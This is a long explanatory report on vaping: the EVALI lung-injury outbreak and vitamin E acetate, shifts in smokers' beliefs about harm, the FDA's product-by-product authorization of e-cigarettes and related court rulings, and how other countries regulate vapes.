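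The CDC's last update, *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020), reports 2,807 hospital cases or deaths, including 68 confirmed deaths. Half the patients were under 25, though those who died were mostly older. Of the 2,022 patients whose vaping products were known, 82% had used products containing THC, the compound in cannabis that produces the high, and 57% had used products containing nicotine. Many had used both, but 14% reported using only nicotine. Most of the THC users who named a source had got their products only from informal suppliers, such as friends, dealers and online sellers.

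### Vitamin E acetate

Vitamin E acetate is common in skin creams and food supplements, and is usually harmless when applied to the skin or swallowed. Makers of illicit cannabis cartridges used it to dilute THC oil without thinning it, so that a weak product looked pure. A New York State laboratory found high concentrations of it in patients' devices, and on 5 September the state's health department issued the country's first public warning about it, according to *Investigation of Vaping Fluids Recovered From New York State E-Cigarette or Vaping*.

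Researchers then looked for vitamin E acetate in patients' lungs, using fluid that doctors collect by rinsing part of the lung with salt water. In November, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) reported on 29 patients from ten states in *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak*. Every sample contained vitamin E acetate, while 82% contained THC and 62% contained nicotine, according to *Review of Cases of E-Cigarette or Vaping Product Use-Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)*. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2020), Blount and a larger team compared 51 patients with 99 people without the illness, and found the additive in 48 of the patients and none of the others. They also tested for plant oils, petroleum distillates and other suspected substances, and found only coconut oil and limonene, in one patient each.

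The comparison group consisted of people who had never smoked, people who smoked only cigarettes and people who vaped only nicotine, according to *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health*. It apparently included no healthy people who vaped cannabis. The result therefore shows that nicotine vapers do not normally have vitamin E acetate in their lungs, but it can't by itself rule out that something else in the same cartridges caused the injuries. Other evidence partly addresses this uncertainty. Minnesota's health department found the additive in products from 11 of 12 patients, but in none of ten products from 2018, before the outbreak. Mice that inhaled it developed fat-laden immune cells in their lungs, as many patients had.

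The geography of the outbreak also suggests that nicotine vapes were not the cause. East, Reid and colleagues (2022) note in *Exposure to Negative News Stories About Vaping, and Harm Perceptions of Vaping* that Canada reported 20 cases and the United Kingdom two possible ones, both in people who had recently vaped synthetic cannabis. Millions of British adults were vaping nicotine at the time, so if ordinary nicotine liquid caused the illness, British hospitals should have seen far more cases.

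The patients who reported only nicotine are harder to explain. Some may have hidden their cannabis use, especially minors and people in states where it was illegal, and others may not have known what they were inhaling. Of the patients with data, 18% did not report using THC. If every case involved THC, nearly one in five of these patients was mistaken or lying, which is a high proportion but a believable one. In the first 29 samples, vitamin E acetate was present even in patients with no detectable THC, so a negative THC test did not rule out exposure to the additive. Doctors also diagnosed EVALI by excluding other causes, so some of these patients may have had a different illness.

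The three patients without vitamin E acetate in their lung fluid are weak evidence against it as the cause. *E-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury*, a clinical review, notes that a test could miss the substance if too much time had passed since the patient last vaped. The review still did not call vitamin E acetate the cause of every case, and the CDC said it could not rule out a contribution from other chemicals.

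*Pulmonary Toxicity and the Pathophysiology of Electronic Cigarette, or Vaping Product, Use* takes a much more alarming view. It argues that because the illness developed so fast, most people who vape nicotine or THC probably have milder reactions in their lungs, and that the EVALI cases are the "tip of the iceberg". The outbreak is poor evidence that nicotine vapes cause milder injuries, since it nearly disappeared within six months while millions of Americans kept vaping nicotine, though they may well cause such injuries.

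### A warning about every vape

The CDC's general warning was a reasonable precaution in September 2019. The agency did not know the cause, many patients had used nicotine, and a warning about cannabis alone might have left some people using whatever was injuring them.

The CDC also wanted to discourage young people from vaping anything. Its testimony to Congress that November, *Examining the Response to Lung Illnesses and Rising Youth Electronic Cigarette Use*, argues for warning them "irrespective of the substances" they vaped, because both THC and nicotine can have lasting effects on the developing brain. This is sensible advice for teenagers. But it combined a warning about poisoning with a campaign against addiction, and adults who had switched from cigarettes to vapes needed to know which of the two applied to them.

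Critics think the CDC took too long to make this distinction. Reason Foundation's *Congress must hold CDC accountable for its vaping missteps*, an article from a libertarian think tank, criticises the agency for not dropping its general advice until January 2020. By then it had known the results from the first 29 patients for about two months. Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre at the time, told Scienceline's *Vaping is less harmful than smoking, experts say* (2026) that his agency had stressed the connection with cannabis vapes, while the CDC "was in a different place". In its last update, the CDC did tell adults who vaped nicotine instead of smoking not to go back to cigarettes.

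In August 2021, 75 experts, including seven past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, asked the CDC to drop the name "EVALI", in which the E stands for "e-cigarette", because most people take that word to mean a nicotine vape. They cited a poll in which two-thirds of respondents associated the deaths with e-cigarettes "such as JUUL" and 28% with cannabis vapes. They proposed calling the illness "adulterated THC vaping associated lung injury". The CDC refused a month later, citing the remaining uncertainty and the 14% of patients who had reported using only nicotine products.

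Filter's *Will the CDC Finally Abandon the Damaging Term “EVALI”?* describes this exchange. It is an opinion article by a former vape shop owner, and the magazine's publisher has taken grants from Juul Labs. The article adds that Michael Pesko, an economist who helped lead the petition, wrote to the CDC again in April 2026.

Several American academics and Iowa's attorney general had repeated the complaint in a 2022 editorial in the journal *Addiction*, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Glantz (2022), in *E-cig advocates criticize CDC for promoting health misinformation with their own misinformation*, replied that most of those who signed the petition were economists and none was a lung specialist. The absence of lung specialists is relevant to the 14%, but much less relevant to whether the name misleads the public.

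The critics probably have the stronger argument about the name, but the name can't explain the initial alarm, because news coverage peaked in September 2019 and the CDC did not introduce the name until October.

### What smokers believe

The Smoking Toolkit Study, a monthly survey, has asked smokers in England since 2014 whether, "compared to regular cigarettes", they think electronic cigarettes are "more, less, or equally harmful to health". The first two rows below come from *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* (Jackson, Tattan-Birch and colleagues, 2024), which analysed answers from 28,393 people. The last row covers all of Great Britain and comes from *Changes in harm perceptions of e-cigarettes compared with cigarettes following the announcement* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026).

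| Smokers' answers (%) | Less harmful | Equally harmful | More harmful | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| June 2023 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 23.3 | 16.4 |
| June 2025 | 18.7 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 12.5 |

ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable views of vaping than the Toolkit Study does. In its survey of Great Britain, 52% of smokers thought vaping at least as harmful as smoking, and 29% thought it less harmful. ASH surveys people online and the Toolkit Study now interviews them by telephone, which may explain part of the difference. Among ASH's respondents who worked in health or social care, 52% thought vaping at least as harmful as smoking, down from 60% a year earlier.

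American views of e-cigarettes had become less favorable well before the outbreak. *Changing Perceptions of Harm of e-Cigarette vs Cigarette Use Among Adults* reports that the share of smokers who thought e-cigarettes less harmful than cigarettes fell from 44.7% in 2012 to 33.5% in 2017. The share who thought the harm about the same rose from 11.0% to 33.9%, while the share who answered "do not know" fell from 43.5% to 27.1%. Much of the change may therefore have come from people who had no opinion at first and later decided the harm was about the same.

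Later American figures are lower still. *Interventions to change vaping harm perceptions and associations between harm perceptions* (East, Simonavičius and colleagues, 2025) cites a fall from 42% of all adults in 2013 to 16% in 2019, and Scienceline cites 12.3% of smokers in 2021. These figures should not be combined into one trend, because surveys word the question differently and sometimes change it. The PATH study, for example, broadened its question in the third round to cover other electronic nicotine products, according to *Perception of the relative harm of electronic cigarettes compared to cigarettes*.

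### The outbreak and what came after

ASH runs its survey every February and March, so the 2019 survey came before the wave of cases and the 2020 survey just after it. This timing helps separate the outbreak's effects from those of other causes.

| British smokers (%) | 2013 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping as harmful or more | 10 | 22 | 34 | 32 | 50 | 52 |
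| Vaping less harmful | 49 | 48 | 39 | 42 | 33 | 29 |

The share of people who believed vaping was at least as harmful as smoking rose by 12 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, after barely changing for three years. The outbreak is the obvious explanation for that jump, which makes up less than a third of the 42-point rise since 2013. Nearly half of the total rise came after 2022.

Monthly data tie the jump more closely to the autumn of 2019. *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm* (Tattan-Birch, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,833 English smokers interviewed from January to July 2019 with 1,382 interviewed from August to December. The share who thought vaping less harmful fell from 37.0% to 30.9%, and the share who thought it more harmful rose from 12.7% to 17.2%.

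It is less clear how long the effect lasted. In the Toolkit Study, the shares answering "less harmful" and "more harmful" returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2020, and Jackson and colleagues call the change short-lived. But the study switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in April 2020, during the apparent recovery. Its researchers have compared the two methods and think the results are comparable. ASH's survey, however, always conducted online, shows only a small recovery by 2022, so the change of method may have made the effect look more temporary than it was.

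East and colleagues compared the beliefs of 16- to 19-year-olds in 2022 across three countries that the outbreak had affected to very different degrees. They asked participants whether vaping is less harmful than smoking, about as harmful or more harmful.

| Young people (%) | Less harmful, 2017 | Less harmful, early 2020 | Mostly negative news, 2017 | Mostly negative news, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
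| England | 77.3 | 62.2 | 12.6 | 34.2 |
| Canada | 66.3 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 56.9 |
| United States | 61.3 | 34.0 | 18.0 | 64.6 |

Beliefs about vaping worsened most in the United States, which had almost all the lung injury cases, and least in England. They remained worse in August 2020, after young people had begun to notice fewer negative stories. Press coverage seems to link the outbreak to the change in beliefs, but the evidence from individuals is mixed. Young people who had noticed mostly negative news were more likely to worry about their health and to think that vaping does harm within a year, but they were not clearly more likely to misjudge how harmful it is compared with smoking.

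Campaigns aimed at young people probably contributed. In 2018 the FDA began showing teenagers an advertisement in which wormlike creatures crawled under the skin of young vapers. Zeller told Scienceline that his agency had tried to keep such advertisements away from adults. Megan Piper, a tobacco researcher at the University of Wisconsin, called the campaign excellent but thought it had spread the idea that nicotine is the dangerous part of tobacco products. East and colleagues' 2025 review offers some support for this worry. It found that messages saying vaping is harmful and addictive also made people more likely to believe that vaping is as harmful as smoking, in both of the studies of young people that measured this and in five of eight studies of adults.

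The decline in Britain after 2021 coincided with the spread of disposable e-cigarettes among teenagers, which the news covered heavily. In the Toolkit Study, the belief that vaping is more harmful than smoking rose most among adults under 35 and not at all among those over 65. This pattern could reflect the coverage's focus on risks to young people, though Jackson and colleagues describe their explanations as speculation.

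In January 2024 the government announced a ban on disposable vapes. Some researchers expected the announcement to make beliefs about vaping less accurate, since people might infer that all vapes were dangerous. The share of smokers who thought vaping less harmful than smoking shrank by about 20% a year in the two years before the announcement, and by about 8% a year in the seventeen months after it. Officials accompanied the announcement with the message "if you smoke, vaping is much safer; if you don't smoke, don't vape", which may have helped. The decline may also have slowed because most of the smokers who were open to changing their minds had already done so.

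### Beliefs and deaths

The harm-reduction camp argues that false beliefs about vaping cause deaths, because smokers who think it is no safer than smoking have no health reason to switch. David Abrams told Scienceline that the misinformation was "in some ways, tantamount to murder". The argument holds only if beliefs change what smokers do.

There is reasonable evidence that beliefs about the relative harm of vaping and smoking affect whether people smoke. In East and colleagues' review, five of six studies that followed adults over time linked these beliefs with later smoking. People who thought vaping less harmful were more likely to switch, and those who thought it equally or more harmful were more likely to relapse. In ASH's survey, 52% of non-vaping smokers who thought vaping less harmful were interested in a free vape from a health professional, compared with 37% of those who thought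 it equally harmful and 29% of those who thought it more harmful. False beliefs may also lead vapers to return to cigarettes. Among people who had used some method to try to quit vaping, 33% of those who thought vaping more harmful than smoking had used cigarettes to do so, compared with 14% of those who thought it less harmful.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many more smokers might quit if they no longer overestimated the harm of vaping. About 4 million British smokers do not vape, and some 2.4 million of them think vaping is at least as harmful as smoking. If correcting that belief made them as interested in a free vape as better-informed smokers are, about 430,000 more would want one. If they all tried to quit, at the trials' rate of four extra quitters per hundred, about 17,000 more would succeed. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it is well below the 30,000 to 50,000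 extra quitters a year that vaping may already produce in England.

Even this may be too high, because smokers who already like the idea of vaping may be more willing to believe it is safer. Beliefs and behaviour can also be only loosely connected. In ASH's own data, the share of British smokers who vaped rose from 17% to 32% between 2021 and 2024, while the share who thought vaping at least as harmful as smoking rose from 32% to 50%. Vaping apparently increased despite these beliefs because cheap disposables attracted smokers faster than bad news put them off.

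The precautionary camp can reply that some of the uncertainty is real. Nobody knows the effects of forty years of vaping, and Glantz's pooled studies of heart disease found no reliable difference between vapers and smokers. Researchers sometimes count "don't know" as a misperception, which seems harsh on people who may only be admitting that they haven't read the evidence. Uncertainty is a weaker defence of the answer "equally harmful", because vapers take in much less of most toxicants than smokers do. It does not justify "more harmful", which nearly a third of British smokers answered in 2025 and which even Glantz's figures do not support.

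A second reply is that the warnings may have protected children. Eight of the nine relevant studies in East and colleagues' review found that young people who saw less harm in vaping were more likely to start or to vape more. Tattan-Birch and colleagues accept that the outbreak may have deterred young people who had never smoked from vaping. Vaping in American high schools fell steeply after 2019, but it is hard to say how much fear contributed, because the pandemic closed schools soon after the outbreak and Congress raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019.

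### Correcting beliefs

Warnings to teenagers don't have to mislead smokers, since vaping can be harmful and still be much less harmful than smoking. But both groups hear the same messages. In four of seven studies, young people who thought vaping was less harmful than smoking were more likely to start vaping, so an accurate message for smokers might lead some teenagers to start.

East and colleagues found 46 studies of attempts to change beliefs about vaping, using leaflets, videos, school lessons and video games. Most of the attempts moved people's beliefs towards the message. Ten of the 16 adult studies that measured beliefs about relative harm found an effect, and messages that vaping is less harmful than smoking and can help people quit made adults' beliefs more accurate. But many of the studies were at high risk of bias, and 38 of the 46 measured beliefs only before the message and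 immediately after it. Those studies can't show whether a correction lasts after people see more alarming news, or whether it leads anyone to stop smoking.

The FDA tried to develop its own campaign to correct adults' beliefs about nicotine, including the common belief that it causes cancer. Zeller said that several rounds of research had not produced an effective message by the time he retired in 2022, and the campaign has not appeared.

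## The FDA's product-by-product approval of e-cigarettes

The FDA has had more power over which vapes Americans can legally buy than over what they believe about vaping. A company needs the agency's permission, called premarket authorization, for each device and each liquid it sells. By May 2026, Americans could legally buy 45 e-cigarettes, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026). But the Associated Press reported that month that, by some estimates, unauthorized disposables from China make up 80% of sales.

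### The public health test

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the FDA must refuse a new product unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This means the maker must show a net benefit to the whole population. The agency has to consider both how likely current users are to stop and how likely non-users are to start.

In *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Cory Wilson (2026) summed up the law's aim as maximizing the chance that smokers quit and minimizing the risk that non-smokers start. These goals can conflict because the same flavour, such as mango, may attract both groups.

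The FDA's solution was to use tobacco-flavoured vapes as a baseline, since few teenagers want them. Other flavours attract more teenagers, so their makers must show that they also get more adults off cigarettes than a tobacco flavour does. Lawyers call this the comparative-efficacy standard. In the terms of the net-benefit calculation, and leaving aside smokers who would have quit anyway, a flavoured vape passes if

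ΔS(1 − r) > ΔN[(1 − g)r + g]

Here ΔS is the number of extra smokers who switch because of the flavour, and ΔN is the number of extra non-smokers who start. Offsetting 100 extra newcomers takes about 10 extra switchers with the hopeful case's values for r and g, and about 82 with the gloomy case's. Neither Congress nor the FDA has set how many switchers are needed to offset each newcomer, so two reviewers could agree on the evidence about a product but disagree about whether it passes.

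The comparison also assumes that a smoker who can't buy a mango vape will use a tobacco-flavoured one. If she keeps smoking instead, the FDA has compared the mango vape with the wrong alternative.

### From seized imports to six million applications

The FDA first tried to treat e-cigarettes as medicines, and stopped shipments at the border because it had not approved them. Sottera, which sold the NJOY brand, challenged this in court. In December 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes only as tobacco products, unless sellers made therapeutic claims for them. Companies therefore did not have to prove that their e-cigarettes worked as treatments, as long as they did not advertise them as a way to quit smoking.

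The 2009 Act automatically covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. To regulate anything else, the FDA had to "deem" it a tobacco product, and it did not do this for e-cigarettes until 2016, nine years after they went on sale in the United States. Nearly every vape in the country then became technically illegal, but the agency gave companies several years to apply for approval and left their products on sale in the meantime. Health groups sued over the delay, a federal judge in Maryland sided with them in 2019, and the deadline was brought forward to 9 September 2020.

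Companies have applied to sell more than six million products. The number is this high because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product, and one company, JD Nova Group, accounted for about 4.5 million of them.

### Mass denials

The FDA had suggested in its guidance that applicants would probably not need new long-term studies. In 2021 it began to deny flavoured products in bulk, typically because the maker had no randomized trial, study that followed smokers over time, or other reliable evidence that the flavour helped smokers switch from cigarettes. It has since denied more than 1.2 million of them.

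Such evidence requires large, expensive trials. Suppose 10% of smokers quit with a tobacco-flavoured vape and 12% with a mango one. A trial would need about 3,800 smokers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 7,600 is more than a quarter of the number of participants in all 80 of Cochrane's trials, and the result would apply to only one company's mango vape.

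Triton, a Texas company that makes flavoured liquids, complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after companies applied. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered the complaint in *Wages and White Lion Investments v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). According to *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, the FDA had also called marketing plans "critical" but then skipped applicants' plans for the sake of "efficiency".

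The full Fifth Circuit ruled for Triton in 2024, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it, holding that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence. The justices left the lower court to decide whether it made any difference that the FDA had ignored the marketing plans. The American Medical Association's *High court sends e-cigarette case back to 5th Circuit* lists the medical and campaign groups that backed the FDA, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

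Menthol was a harder case, since millions of Americans smoke menthol cigarettes and might want a vape that tastes similar. The FDA at first treated menthol separately from other flavours, but in October 2022 it decided to apply the same standard, because national data had not shown that menthol smokers who wanted to quit or switch preferred menthol vapes to tobacco-flavoured ones.

In June 2022 the FDA ordered Juul off the market. Its stated reason was gaps and contradictions in the company's toxicology data, including data on chemicals that might leach from the pods, rather than teenage use. A court paused the order the next day, the FDA soon suspended it, and in 2024 the agency withdrew it and resumed its review. The pods stayed on sale throughout. In July 2025 the FDA authorized Juul's tobacco and menthol pods. Juul had submitted research involving 50,000 people and shown that menthol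 users were significantly more likely than tobacco-flavour users to quit or cut down on cigarettes. The company that did most to create the problem of youth vaping was therefore able to meet a standard that hundreds of small companies had failed to meet.

### Mango, blueberry and a telephone

On 5 May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorized its first fruit flavours, a mango and a blueberry pod from Glas, a small Los Angeles company, along with two menthols. To use the device, customers must prove their age with government ID and pair the device with their phone by Bluetooth. It stops working away from the phone, and the app makes random biometric checks on who is using it.

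According to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press story, the agency published its reasons more than a month later in a six-page memo, while the equivalent document for Juul's menthol pods ran to more than 90 pages. Smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely during a three-month study, but the FDA found no statistically significant difference between the fruit flavours and a tobacco flavour. The result means that Glas had not met the standard that Juul met, but it doesn't show that fruit flavours are useless to smokers. The FDA didn't say how many smokers took part, and if only a few hundred did, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

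The FDA decided that Glas did not have to meet that requirement. If the lock keeps young people away, ΔN is close to zero, and a flavour with no extra benefit does no extra harm. This is a reasonable application of the test, but it depends on the lock working. The agency relied on evidence that most adults could set up the device, while "youth and young adults could not". That evidence has little bearing on what happens when an older friend sets it up. In *FDA's Authorization of Fruit-Flavored Glas E-Cigarettes Is Big Step Backward*, Yolonda Richardson (2026), president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, pointed out that in March the FDA itself had written of a "current lack of real world experience" with such technology.

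Low youth use of Glas would not prove that the lock works, because teenagers have no reason to defeat it when a nearby shop sells unlocked flavored disposables. The lock may also discourage the smokers who most need an alternative, such as those who have no smartphone or no patience for the setup.

### White House pressure and sale before review

Donald Trump promised during his campaign to "save" vaping. CBS News' *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had pressed Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, to approve flavoured vapes. Makary resigned a week after the Glas decision. In November he told Politico that White House and health department aides had pushed for more vape approvals and accused them of "catering to lobbyists", according to *Former FDA Head Accuses Administration of Favoring Vape Industry* (2026) in Tobacco Reporter,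 an industry trade magazine. Politico noted that other disputes had contributed to his departure.

FDA reviewers had supported several of Glas's flavours in February, and one of Makary's deputies blocked them, so Makary's account doesn't show that politicians overruled the scientists. But the pressure, the late memo and the missing numbers make the decision harder to trust.

The case against the FDA's next step is stronger. Days before Makary left, the agency issued guidance that lets companies sell certain vapes and nicotine pouches while it is still reviewing them. It plans to list products it generally won't take action against, and to focus enforcement on products with features such as toy-like designs. Two staff members told the Associated Press that some enforcement officials learned of the policy the night before it was issued. The agency did not ask for public comment.

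As written, the guidance seems to cover only applications that have reached scientific review, and few get that far. Brian King expects large tobacco companies to benefit most. He ran the FDA's tobacco centre when it tightened the rule on menthol, and now works for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Tony Abboud, who lobbies for smaller vape companies, has a similar worry. Juul defends the change by arguing that flavoured vapes are on sale anyway, and that the only choice is whether to regulate them.

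Health groups have sued in a federal court in Maryland to overturn the guidance. Their earlier suit in the same court brought the deadline forward. *Vape Group, Makers Want In On FDA E-Cig Enforcement Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that an industry association and two manufacturers want to join the case on the government's side. According to *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* (Capriel, 2026), the maker of the Naked 100 liquids also wants to defend the policy and told the court that its products might otherwise come off the shelves.

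### The August ruling

On 19 August 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges overturned the FDA's denials of products from NicQuid, a maker of nicotine liquids, and several other companies. The decision, *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), concerns procedure. American agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt any rule that binds the public. They may also develop standards case by case, as courts do, and the FDA argued that it had done so.

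The judges held that the comparative-efficacy standard was really a general rule. It applied to an unlimited number of future applicants, reviewers had no real freedom to depart from it, and officials had worked it out in internal memos before applying it to anyone. Companies learned of it only when the FDA turned them down. The judges did not believe that more than a million products could have had materially identical facts. (They might have found this easier to believe had they considered how many of the products were the same liquid in another strength or bottle.)

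The ruling cancels only these companies' denials. It doesn't make flavoured vapes legal, and the FDA could adopt the same standard again after taking public comments. In June, another panel of the same court had upheld an FDA denial of menthol e-cigarettes. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the August opinion, sat on both panels. The June panel ruled that the standard was not a "tobacco product standard" under the 2009 Act, but left open the broader argument that succeeded in August.

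The FDA does not appear to have appealed. On 18 November it withdrew its denials of 280 flavoured products from Charlie's Holdings, citing the August ruling, according to the company's account in *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products* (Tobacco Reporter, 2026). The products returned to the review queue but did not become legal to sell. Twelve days later, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales* (Curley, 2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, had upheld the denial of another company's flavours and found no fault with the FDA's process. Where a company sues may therefore determine whether it wins. NicQuid is based outside the Fifth Circuit but could sue there because it joined with a vape seller in Texas.

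### Flavour restrictions and cigarettes

The best evidence on the effects of removing flavours comes from states and cities that restricted them. Abigail Friedman, a health economist at Yale, has led the best-known studies. In 2024 she, Michael Pesko and a colleague reported that, relative to trends elsewhere, daily vaping among 18- to 29-year-olds fell by 3.6 percentage points in states that restricted flavoured vapes, while daily smoking rose by 2.2 points.

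If the restrictions caused both changes, they improved these young adults' health only if vaping is more than about 61% as harmful as smoking (2.2 ÷ 3.6), which few researchers believe. But only a handful of states had such laws, several introduced them around the time of the lung injury outbreak and the pandemic, and both estimates have wide margins of error. The calculation also leaves out addiction itself and teenagers too young for the survey.

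Another study by Friedman and colleagues used shop sales data and found that about a dozen extra cigarettes were sold for every small vape pod that went unsold because of a flavour restriction. Such data miss most specialist vape shops and online sellers, so they cannot show how many customers bought flavoured e-cigarettes elsewhere.

Her most quoted result is her weakest. In 2021 she reported that the odds of smoking among San Francisco's high school students had more than doubled, relative to other districts, after the city banned flavoured tobacco products. Critics then showed that the San Francisco students had answered the survey in late 2018, before the city began enforcing the ban. Some shops may have complied early, but the study can't show much about the ban's effects.

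Massachusetts provides some evidence on the other side. In 2020 it banned flavours, including menthol, in both vapes and cigarettes, and researchers at the American Cancer Society found that cigarette sales there fell relative to comparison states. Some smokers crossed into New Hampshire to buy menthols, which exaggerates the decline. The result is also weak evidence about restricting vapes alone, since the law removed the menthol cigarettes that vapers might have gone back to.

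Together, the studies suggest that removing flavours from vapes but not from cigarettes leads some young adults to return to smoking, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. They are an imperfect guide to the effects of the FDA's policy, because its denials never made flavoured vapes hard to find. Friedman's results may be more useful as a warning of what would happen if the FDA did remove flavoured vapes from the market.

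### Approval before sale in practice

In practice, the FDA did not test e-cigarettes before they were sold. Millions of people were already using them when the 2016 rule took effect, so the agency had to take products people liked off the market rather than keep unfamiliar ones out. Its refusals also mainly affected the companies that obeyed them. After the FDA targeted sweet flavours in cartridges in 2020, it observed young people switching to disposables in the same flavours.

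The effect of the denials is unclear. Vaping among high school students fell by more than two-thirds between 2019 and 2024. The crackdown on flavours probably helped by keeping mango pods out of national advertising and chain stores, but some of the decline must have had other causes, such as the higher legal age and the pandemic. And the vast majority of teenagers who still vape use fruit- and candy-flavoured products that the FDA never authorized.

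The cost of the system has favoured large companies. Only five companies have won authorization for vapes. Cigarette makers own three of them, and Altria owned about a third of a fourth, Juul, until 2023. The 67 nicotine pouches authorized so far also include brands from all three of the market's largest companies, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes 24 VELO Pouch Products* (2026). Companies can also sell their applications. Charlie's Holdings sold the rights to 16 products for $7.5 million, about $470,000 each, and will receive more if the buyers meet certain conditions.

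Small companies that objected to the expense have had mixed results in court. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's finding that its 2021 application rule would not do significant economic harm to many small firms, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule* (2026). A Florida judge leaned toward the opposite conclusion in a case about nicotine pouches, according to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*. Subsidiaries of two large companies, Altria and Reynolds, are challenging the rule on different grounds. They object that the FDA takes years longer to review applications than the law allows while illegal Chinese vapes are widely sold, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

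Most cigarettes don't have to pass the test. A brand that was on sale in February 2007 needs no authorization, and a newer one can usually qualify by being substantially equivalent to an old one. Congress banned most flavours in cigarettes, but not menthol, and barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes. The agency proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and a limit on nicotine in January 2025, but has finalized neither. Makers of established menthol cigarettes therefore don't have to show that their products have any benefit, while makers of menthol e-cigarettes have to show that theirs offer a greater benefit than tobacco-flavoured ones.

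The light-cigarette episode is still a good reason to require evidence before sale and to put the burden of proof on the seller. The 2009 Act's test of whether a product does more good than harm across the population is also the right one. But the FDA treated evidence of harm and evidence of benefit unevenly. It relied on general research for the risk that flavours pose to teenagers, yet rejected NicQuid's surveys of adults partly because they did not cover NicQuid's own products.

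The question of whether fruit flavours help smokers switch is largely the same for every company. The government could pay for one large trial, publish the results, and ask each applicant only for evidence about its own device, such as what is in the aerosol. That would cost small companies much less, and the answer on flavours would not depend on a study designed by a seller. The FDA would still have to get illegal disposables off the shelves.

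## How other countries regulate vaping, and what followed

Few governments try to judge e-cigarettes one product at a time, as the FDA does. Most have chosen one of four simpler approaches: banning their sale, treating them as medicines, allowing them as consumer products under restrictions, or leaving them largely unregulated.

In 2024, 42 countries with a combined 2.7 billion people banned the sale of e-cigarettes, according to WHO figures quoted in *New WHO report details progress and problems in global tobacco control* (Glantz, 2025). Another 91 had at least one other rule, and Asian Trader, a British retail magazine, reports that 62 had none. The 91 include both countries that sell vapes only in pharmacies and countries that only restrict advertising, so the count doesn't show how many treat vapes as medicines. In 2021, UN News' *Progress on tobacco fight, but new nicotine products pose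 increasing threat* reported that 79 countries had partial rules and 84 had none, which left 32 with bans. Rich countries are the most likely to regulate vapes. Nearly 90% of them ban or restrict sales, compared with 27% of low-income countries.

### Bans in India, Brazil and Singapore

India banned the manufacture, import, sale and advertising of e-cigarettes in September 2019. In the national survey of 2016–17, 10.7% of adults smoked, down from 14.0% in 2009–10, and only about 0.02% vaped, so the ban mostly prevented a market from forming. Cigarettes stayed legal, and critics pointed out that state-controlled institutions owned more than a quarter of ITC, the largest Indian cigarette company. Critics also object to foundations funding such policies in poorer countries. Smoking was already falling before the ban, and because so few smokers had been vaping, later changes in the smoking rate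 are weak evidence of the ban's effect.

Brazil is a better test, because its ban dates from 2009 and vapes reached the country anyway. In the health ministry's telephone survey of the state capitals, adult smoking fell from about 16% in 2006 to 9.3% in 2023. Over those years Brazil also raised cigarette taxes sharply and banned smoking in enclosed public places. The ministry then reported a rise to 11.6% in 2024, after several years when the cigarette tax had not kept up with inflation. Only 2% to 3% of adults vaped, but in a 2019 school survey, 16.8% of pupils aged 13 to 17 had tried a vape.

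Lighter rules do not always lead to more youth vaping. The Philippines lets shops sell vapes to anyone over 18, except within 100 metres of a school. HeadTopics' *Global Youth Tobacco Survey Shows Rise in Filipino Student Vaping* reports that 12.8% of pupils aged 13 to 15 were vaping in 2024, down from 14.1% in 2019, although the share who had ever tried it rose slightly.

Singapore has gone further than most countries. Since 2018 it has punished people for buying, owning or using a vape, as well as for selling one. Daily smoking fell from 13.9% in 2010 to 10.1% in 2020 and 8.8% in 2023, so the decline began well before the law on possession. In 2025 the health minister said that about a third of roughly 100 seized vapes contained etomidate, an anaesthetic. That September the government raised the fines for users and introduced long prison terms for people who supply vapes containing the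 drug. Nobody knows the true vaping rate, because anyone who reports vaping to a survey is admitting an offence.

### Heated tobacco in Japan

Japan treats nicotine vaping liquid as a medicine and has not licensed any for sale. Tobacco companies sold heated tobacco there instead, starting with Philip Morris International's IQOS in 2014. Cigarette sales fell by about half between 2015 and 2021. Supporters of harm reduction often cite this decline alongside Swedish snus. Cigarette taxes also rose three times from 2018 to 2021, and a law restricting indoor smoking took full effect in 2020.

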